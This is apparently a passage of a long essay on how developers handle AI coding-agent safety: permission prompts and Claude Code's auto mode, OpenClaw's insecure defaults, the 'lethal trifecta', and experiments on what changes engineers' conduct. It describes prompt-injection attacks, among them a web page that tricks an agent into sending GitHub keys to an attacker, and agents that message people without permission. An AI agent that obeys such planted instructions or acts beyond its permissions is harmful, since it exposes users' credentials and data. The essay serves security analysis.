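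Dropping the check may even be sensible. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate) and a user catches 13.6 per cent of those. She would read about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command she stopped, which would take about ten hours at five seconds per prompt. Somebody could therefore abandon the prompts without being reckless, especially if a sandbox would take only a few minutes to set up.

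In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

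Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands planted in the test. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

Anthropic sells the tool and benefits when people let it run for longer, so independent tests would be welcome. One of its comparisons is also hard to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, serious harm the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest. The test with planted commands is stronger because the people and auto mode faced the same commands.

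The new default also makes later usage figures less informative about norms. If nearly everyone lets agents run in 2027, that may only mean that few people change the default.

### What developers write down

Developers can also give an agent standing instructions in a file that it loads at the start of each session, recording what a project's members think an agent most needs to know. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public repositories and classified a random sample of 332 by hand. Of the sample, 75.9 per cent contained instructions about testing the code and 14.8 per cent mentioned security. The security figure represents about 49 files, so the share in the whole collection could plausibly be from 11 to 19 per cent.

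A careful developer may still write a file that doesn't mention security, because a small library may hold no secrets or the maintainer may have limited the agent's access in other ways. The maintainers were clearly still paying attention to their files, since they had changed most of them more than once. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions. Developers seem to add an instruction when the agent does something that annoys them, and they notice broken tests every day but may not notice a leaked password for months.

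A written rule may have no mechanism to enforce it. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) estimates that only about 4 to 16 per cent of the security rules in 481 such files match a control built into Claude Code.

Saved approvals are another written record, and some developers have published theirs by accident. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the program saves the command, including any password in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories. The owners had presumably never checked what they had saved, but the design is partly at fault because few people would expect a list of permissions to contain passwords.

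### OpenClaw

Unlike Claude Code, which is run by a company that can quickly change its default settings, OpenClaw began as one programmer's hobby. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it was later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can browse the web, read files, send messages and remember earlier conversations. Users can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that anyone can publish.

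OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that it gained over 85,000 GitHub stars and 11,500 forks in about a week. By April it had 347,000 stars (Goodin, *OpenClaw gives users yet another reason to be freaked out about security*, 2026). Starring a project takes one click, so these numbers measure interest better than use, but newcomers could also see from them that many other engineers approved.

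By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without requiring approval. A May 2026 version of the project's security guide calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself." The design assumes that each copy has one trusted owner. Trusting the owner is reasonable, but the agent also reads email and web pages from strangers, which can be unsafe even if the owner is trustworthy.

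The guide warns that no setup is "perfectly secure", advises users to start with the smallest access that works, and offers a command that checks their settings for common mistakes. It also includes a stricter configuration that users can copy, which blocks commands altogether. But users who install the program without reading the guide start with a lot of access. The guide lists complaints that the project usually closes without action, including prompt injections that don't break through one of its other barriers. Researchers who report such attacks therefore learn that the project doesn't count them as flaws.

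Security problems in OpenClaw appeared quickly. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) warned on 4 February of a flaw that researchers at the firm DepthFirst had found in late January. Users also reported that hundreds of badly configured copies were exposing keys and private chats on the internet. Goodin describes another flaw, fixed by April, that let attackers silently gain administrator access without logging in. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on an attack that used the skills themselves, and anyone who installs a stranger's skill is trusting that person with whatever their agent can reach.

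The project responded to the flaws by appointing as its lead security adviser a researcher who had publicly shown how to break into it, and by promising to answer complete reports of flaws within 48 hours. In February, Steinberger joined OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said a foundation would take over OpenClaw as an open-source project with the company's support. In his announcement, quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger said he wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and that this would need much more thought about safety.

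The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and that the project has fixed everything it could act on.

The defaults changed less. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a major release at the end of August that rebuilt the browser app and let several people share a session. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register, the release also offered a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and it stored users' secrets unencrypted. In September, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* still stated that commands ran on the owner's machine without prompts, and another page of its documentation describes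 people who keep the defaults as "in good shape". The program does refuse connections from other computers unless the owner has set up a login, which should prevent some exposures like those in January. The project is still adding features (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026).

The makers therefore fixed what they regarded as bugs but kept the behavior they considered central to the product. Constant prompts would be useless to a user who wants an assistant that acts while she sleeps, and she might leave a stricter fork for a more convenient one. But a sandbox doesn't interrupt anyone, so this is a better argument for running without prompts than for leaving the sandbox off.

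### Advice from the same forums

OpenClaw's users also taught each other how to limit the damage. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw and similar tools for *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*. The posts came from 13 Reddit forums and were published between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and people read these and kept 162.

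These posts describe what can happen when an agent has too much freedom. One user's agent, which was connected to Discord and Telegram, began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. A third user warned that OpenClaw kept logins and bank tokens in plain text files.

The 162 posts drew 1,787 comments, 315 of which contained practical advice on protection. Akhond and colleagues divided this advice into 543 suggestions and sorted them into seven groups.

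| Advice | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Give the agent as little access as possible | 27% |
| Run it in a container or on a separate machine | 17% |
| Keep logs and watch what it does | 14% |
| Distrust other people's skills and plugins | 12% |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
| Make it ask a person before risky actions | 10% |
| Restrict its network connections | 10% |

Most of the advice is about what the agent can access, and only a tenth is about approving its actions. One commenter told others never to run it "on bare metal", meaning directly on their own computer, and recommended a container. Another gave the agent a GitHub key that could only propose changes. These users accepted that the agent would act alone, and taught each other to limit the damage from its mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught few planted commands, so this was probably better advice than telling people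 to read every prompt.

The same community spread both the risky practice and the remedies. A newcomer who came to these forums to learn what the agent could do might find a warning in the replies from another user who had seen it go wrong. Orr's technicians passed on repair advice in much the same way. But the forum advice reached fewer people than the default settings, which came with every installation of OpenClaw, because users saw the advice only if they opened the right thread.

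The 162 posts make up about 0.6 per cent of the total, but this share doesn't measure how many users cared about safety. The researchers searched for concrete security concerns, and someone who quietly runs the agent in a container has no reason to post about one. The filter may also have missed some relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study, but the miss rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. That would be some 350 missed posts, more than twice as many as they kept. The most important limitation is that the study counts advice people gave, and nobody knows how many readers followed it.

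### The lethal trifecta

Some of the most common advice on those forums matches a warning that Simon Willison had been giving for months. In 2025 he coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Prompt injection, which he had named three years earlier, can lead to data theft when all three are present.

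In his talk, Willison gave an example from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. A web page contained a polite request for help with "debugging", which involved finding any GitHub keys on the computer and then opening a page on Rehberger's site with the keys in its address. A coding agent called OpenHands could be tricked into obeying, which would send the keys to Rehberger's server. The attack fails if the agent has no keys to find, never reads the page, or can't connect to Rehberger's site.

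The idea probably spread because developers can use it without knowing much about security. They only have to ask three questions about their own setup, and can make it safer by removing whichever part they need least. In October 2025 Meta, which credited Willison among its influences, turned the warning into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. Under the rule, an agent should do no more than two of the following in any one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If it needs to do all three, a person should supervise it, or there should be some other reliable check.

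Meta's version covers more than theft, because "change things" includes deleting them. But it still allows an agent with no access to anything private or sensitive to read strangers' messages and alter files, and a hidden instruction in one of those messages could make it wreck the files. The fallback, human supervision, is also weak if the person approves prompts without reading them. A typical OpenClaw setup does all three things, since it reads email, holds the owner's keys and sends messages, and it also runs commands without asking.

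By August 2026, the people who build these agents were also using Willison's term. An Anthropic engineer wrote that the company should have called its article on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". He was referring to a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with the automatic review in OpenAI's own coding tool, succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time.

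These results are impressive, but they don't show that the problem is solved. The 720 attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, which the designers had tuned against an older Claude model. Attacks tuned against the newer models might succeed more often. Auto mode also accounts for little of the result, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off.

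In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that it had let through 11 per cent of the planted commands, and he asked for independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He was particularly worried about a software package whose instructions have the agent fetch files with a malicious program before running the tests. This would look like ordinary work to both the agent and its reviewer.

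The term's spread is easy to trace. Engineers at Meta and Anthropic learned it and built on it. Its effect on developers' conduct is harder to trace, because there are no figures on how many have removed one of the three parts from their own setups in response.

### Cheering for the shortcut

Willison gave his talk on 21 October 2025 at an unofficial meetup for Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco. He began by telling the audience why they should always use the option that skips permission prompts, whose official name starts with "dangerously". The audience cheered, but nobody cheered when he then said he would also explain why they should never use it.

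An audience of enthusiasts at a single event doesn't represent all developers, and some of them may just have enjoyed the joke. But a cheer is an informal reward, and everyone in the room heard it. Anybody who had felt slightly guilty about skipping the prompts learned that the others did it too and approved, which is how an expectation forms in Bicchieri's terms. Willison shared their enthusiasm and concluded that they should "live dangerously" in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. His warning may have carried more weight because he was a fellow user, like the colleagues whom Orr's technicians trusted over the manual.

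Two months later, Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes from in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although it isn't, particularly when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or drop human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security. Willison agreed, and has predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, though he says he hopes he is wrong.

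The comparison with the space shuttle fits the slow growth of auto-approval and the lack of accidents, but it fits less well where developers have replaced a weak check with a better one. NASA's engineers kept flying with a seal they knew was damaged, whereas a developer who stops clicking "OK" and moves the agent into a sandbox has probably become safer. The comparison applies best to people who drop the prompts and put nothing in their place. Anthropic's figure of one session in four with permission checks off includes both kinds of user, since it doesn't separate sandboxed sessions from the rest.

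Some people who work on AI safety let coding agents run without restrictions on their everyday computers, and others in the field have criticized this as a bad example. Those who run agents this way argue that today's agents have caused no catastrophe and save a lot of time, which matters if the work is important. Some also believe that the real danger will come with a sudden leap to much more capable AI, and that the permissions on one laptop today therefore make no difference.

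The critics mostly accept that a developer who does this now will probably be fine. They object that habits outlast the conditions that made them safe. If models improve a little every couple of months, there will never be an obvious day to start being careful. Developers also see the benefits every day but don't see the risks until something goes wrong, so they will tend to underrate the risks. The critics would rather each developer decide in advance what she is willing to lose, limit the agent's access to that, and then let it work as fast as it can.

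This reply seems right about habits, and it doesn't depend on a view of how AI will develop. But the defenders have a point about the prompts. One developer complained of getting a hundred an hour and approving them without looking closely, because understanding each one would take too long. Another participant runs the agent without prompts inside a container, much as Willison recommends. A third doubted that even this isolation would be enough for long, since the best agents are already nearly as good as human experts at finding ways out.

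## Experiments on what changes engineers' conduct

Usage records can't show what would make developers more careful, because developers chose their own tools, settings and friends. In an experiment, the researcher makes some of those choices. But the experiments most relevant to safety norms mostly used students, app programmers, forum users or paid strangers, so applying their results to AI developers takes some care.

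### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, such as whether to copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

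The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. Excluding the two students who had barely looked at the background page did not change the results.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. Judging by the response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. With groups this small, the experiment probably wouldn't have detected a reduction of ten percentage points. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code of ethics with a vaguer reminder. Participants also reported only what they would do, which may differ from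 what they do at work.

Still, two-fifths of experienced developers chose to cheat the test, and reading a page of principles didn't visibly deter them. Knowing about a news story may have deterred people more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would (p = 0.013). Students weren't randomly assigned to know the story, so those 19 may have been more conscientious to begin with. But the result fits what Orr saw among the copier technicians, who learned more from a story about one broken machine than from a manual.

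### Code that works but isn't secure

Engineers more often look for instructions than for ethical advice. *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment with 54 Android programmers, 89 per cent of them students. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks in an unfinished app, such as storing a user's password. The researchers restricted some participants to Android's official documentation, some to Stack Overflow and some to two books, and let the rest use anything. They didn't mention security beforehand. Each task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked, and the researchers had checked that every source contained a secure one.

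| Source of help | Tasks solved | Solutions that were also secure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Free choice | Just over half | 19 of 29 (66%) |

The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. But the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked and were insecure, while the documentation group produced only three, and most of its other attempts failed. The harm from Stack Overflow therefore depends on what a programmer without it does when she gets stuck. The documentation is safer if she gives up or asks an expert, but if she keeps trying until something works, she may eventually end up with the same insecure code. The share of the documentation group's working solutions that were secure,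 86 per cent, may also overstate the documentation's benefit, because weaker programmers who could have pasted an insecure answer from Stack Overflow may have solved nothing without it.

The experiment is good evidence that peers pass on unsafe practice. Participants did not choose their source of help, so the difference can't come from careless people preferring forums. The threads they read also suggest how it happens. Of the 41 relevant threads, 20 contained code ready to paste. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten mentioned the danger. A reader can tell within a minute whether an answer runs, and will vote for it if it does, but a security hole may not show for years. Some participants knew the code was unsafe, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used it anyway.

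Outside the laboratory, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) traced insecure snippets from the site to 196,403 Android apps. Experience doesn't seem to offer much protection. The 14 professionals in Acar's experiment finished slightly more tasks than the other participants, but the same share of their solutions was secure. A group of 14 is too small to rule out a difference.

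Participants who copied an answer weren't following a norm, because nobody in the laboratory expected them to skip a security check and no colleague would have thought less of them for including one. But a newcomer who pastes the code into a shared project gives the next person an example, and in time people may come to see it as the normal way to do the job.

Many developers now put such questions to an AI assistant, and Stack Overflow gets far fewer new questions than it did before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Assistants learned partly from public code and discussions, so they can pass on other people's habits without the comments that warned against them. Other developers also can't correct an answer given in a private chat. But an assistant can explain a concept to someone who is stuck, and its maker can improve the answer for millions of users at once. The models that found flaws in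 PHP in 2026 clearly contain more knowledge about security than a typical forum thread. Acar's experiment is too old to show whether a developer benefits from that knowledge when she asks only for code that works.

### Watching what other developers do

Developers also ask one another how far to trust coding assistants. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, interviewed 17 developers who read or posted about these tools on sites such as Reddit and GitHub. The interviewees learned what the tools could do from other people's experiences, and used signals from the community to judge individual suggestions the tools made. The researchers then showed 11 developers mock-ups of GitHub Copilot that included such signals.

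These discussions can make developers' trust in AI tools more accurate, but only if developers report failures as readily as successes. Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already took part in the discussions, so their interviews can't show how much other developers rely on them. The interviews also took place in the summer of 2022, when the tools mainly suggested lines of code and a bad suggestion had no effect until a developer accepted it.

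The same kind of influence can spread a precaution. In 2014 a free tool for finding programming errors led developers to a flaw that had been in the X server, a widely used graphics program, since 1991. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) examines why developers so often leave such tools unused. One reason is that when a preventive tool works, nothing happens, so its users have little to show for their effort.

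Some of the same researchers had already interviewed 42 professional developers, a few of whom trusted people with strong reputations online as much as their own colleagues. Witschey and colleagues used what they had learned to design a survey of developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists. Developers who thought security was important were more likely to use security tools, but the strongest predictor was being able to see their peers use them. According to NC State's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers*, the other strong association was with having a boss who expected developers to use the tools. These two factors correspond closely to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations, although a boss can also enforce what she expects.

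The survey can't show that watching peers causes anyone to adopt a security tool, because people who like these tools may seek out colleagues who use them. Combining two samples could also have exaggerated the link between seeing peers use the tools and using them. Only a third of the company sample used security tools, so the researchers added 61 people from mailing lists for users of such tools, 59 of whom used them. People on these lists see other users all the time. Combining the samples can't have created the link entirely, though, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers already correlated with tool use in the company sample.

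### When a quarter of the group won't give in

If people copy their peers, a few stubborn members might change what everyone does. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, yet every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who always used a different name.

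In the five groups where accomplices made up less than a quarter of the group, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where accomplices made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players were using it. In one pair of groups, one extra accomplice was enough to change the outcome.

The researchers' model explains why the change is so sudden. Suppose each player remembers her last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If a fifth of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, the chance that at least seven of those 12 partners used the new name is about 0.4 per cent. If a quarter is committed, it is about 1.4 per cent. These chances are small, but each player who switches raises the chance for everyone else, and beyond a certain point players switch to the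 new name faster than they switch back. Granovetter's threshold model produces the same kind of jump.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent isn't a universal figure. The difference between their game and a safety decision matters more than the exact percentage. In the game, neither name was better or took more effort, and a player who used a different name from her partner lost money at once. A hobbyist who skips a test saves a weekend and loses nothing when she meets someone who ran it. In Bicchieri's terms, the game produced a convention, because the players' interests never conflicted. A committed quarter of careful hobbyists would therefore need to give the others a reason to join in, for example by refusing to build on untested models.

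The game is a better guide to choices where developers mainly want to match each other, such as the format in which projects disclose AI use. The accomplices also succeeded whatever name they promoted, so if a quarter of a server's members always turned off permission prompts, they might change its habits as effectively as a quarter who always used a sandbox.

### Rules at the top of the page

A community can also tell newcomers directly what it expects. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) tested this on r/science, a Reddit forum that had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. For 29 days, software posted a message at the top of some of 2,190 discussions and left it out of the others. The moderators who removed comments didn't know which discussions had the message. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment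 in Online Discussion Groups*, the message listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and added, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion."

The message raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply with the rules by about eight percentage points, from 52.5 per cent. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 per cent on average, which suggests that rules don't necessarily drive people away.

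The message increases both the number of comments from newcomers and the share that are acceptable, but it can still leave moderators with more comments to remove. Suppose a discussion would have drawn 100 comments from newcomers, about 52 of them acceptable. With the message it draws 170, about 104 of them acceptable. The number of acceptable comments doubles, but moderators have to remove about 66 comments instead of 48. An open-source project that posts clear rules for contributors could similarly get better contributions on average and still give its reviewers more work.

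Matias couldn't tell whether the message changed how people behaved or which people chose to comment. This distinction hardly matters for a forum, but it does for model safety, because a careless hobbyist put off by one site's rules can upload the same model elsewhere. The message also combined specific rules, a threat of removal, and the news that 1,200 people supported the rules. Any of these could have caused most of the effect.

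A later experiment suggests that a reminder alone may not be enough. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people an imitation social media feed. Some participants first saw one of seven messages, which either described what other people do or approve of, or encouraged empathy or reflection. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Unlike the r/science moderators, the people sending these messages weren't protecting a forum of their own. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other.

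### Adding model cards

Only one of these experiments took place on a site where people share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote a detailed model card for each, spending about 40 minutes per card. The team compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models that got no new card.

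The researchers added the model cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2 per cent, slightly less than in its comparison group. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12 per cent.

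Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the holiday, on 24 November 2022, fell within three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models were exposed to it too. With so few models, one or two that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the difference.

Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that anyone used a model more safely. A good card might reduce downloads by showing people that the model is wrong for their purpose. The experiment does offer a selfish reason to write documentation, since 40 minutes' work may attract users. That incentive could help a norm of documentation spread among people who care about their reputations, but it rewards cards that look thorough whether or not their authors are candid.

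The trial also couldn't test whether writing a card prompts developers to check their own safety measures, because somebody else wrote the cards for the 42 models. In the position paper *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue, plausibly, that documenting measures against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other risks to children gives developers a natural moment to pause and check them. They also warn that an honest card can lead offenders to models without safeguards.

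In the same study, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 existing cards and found a section on limitations in 17.4 per cent of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90 per cent described the model's architecture, while about 60 per cent mentioned unsuitable uses. The studies used different samples and categories, so they can't show whether documentation of risks has improved.

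### Codes, rules, examples and defaults

Liang's figures also suggest that defaults can change what developers publish without changing their views. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of those a model-building tool had filled in the text automatically, so the developers didn't need to care about emissions or know anyone who did. Anthropic's test with planted commands points to the same advantage, since its automatic reviewer blocked far more of them than people did. But developers don't learn from a default why the precaution is there, and they lose the precaution if they change the setting or switch to another tool.

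Developers can carry their peers' example with them, and it seems to strongly influence what they do. But it spreads bad habits as effectively as good ones, so Acar and colleagues want the official documentation to include more secure examples that programmers can paste. A maintainer could similarly make the safe version of a script the easiest one to copy, which would combine an example with a default.

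The contrast between the ACM code and the r/science message makes specific local rules look more promising than general principles. The message named particular acts, appeared where people were about to commit them, and was backed by moderators. But the experiments also differed in size and in what they measured, and the r/science experiment covered many thousands of real comments. McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed an eight-point improvement like the one Matias found. Their results are therefore weak evidence that principles have no effect, though they are somewhat better evidence that principles alone have little effect.

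Results from students may be too optimistic. In the Volkswagen dilemma, 12 of 63 students would write the software, compared with 42 of 105 professionals. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them. Perhaps experienced workers have learned to do what a client or manager wants. Hobbyists don't have that pressure from a manager, but they also have nobody who can insist on a test.

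Results from forum experiments probably apply best to conduct that others can see. Moderators can read a comment and remove it within minutes, but they can't see whether somebody tested a model at home. A rule to report test results in the model card would be closer to the r/science case than a rule just to test.

### The missing experiments on hobbyists

Kale and colleagues list the hobbyist community among the most urgent open problems in preventing AI-generated child abuse images. They note that safety work usually targets companies, while people who build on those companies' models may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to maintain the safeguards. Education is an established way to prevent child abuse, but they say that educating developers is understudied. They cite research suggesting that many hobbyists program for intellectual stimulation, in which case a difficult safety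 problem might interest them more than a lecture.

They also explain why the gap is hard to fill. Researchers who study these communities risk being harassed and having their personal details published, and developers often become defensive when someone raises the subject. The most direct measurement is also illegal in the United States, where researchers may not generate such images even to test whether a model can. An experimenter would have to measure something else, such as whether uploaders include a safety filter.

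For less sensitive harms, a model-sharing site could run the experiment on its own upload page. Some uploaders would see the ordinary form, and others would see a rule that they should report results from a standard test on harmful requests. A third group could see a card completed by a respected member. For a fourth, the site could run the test automatically and publish the result unless the uploader removed it. If 20 per cent of uploaders normally reported results, the site would need about 1,100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent. It would need more if friends on the same chat server saw different versions and discussed them.

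The researchers would have to look at how people used the results as well as how many they published, because a score showing that a model refuses nothing would be a selling point on a page that advertises the model as "uncensored".
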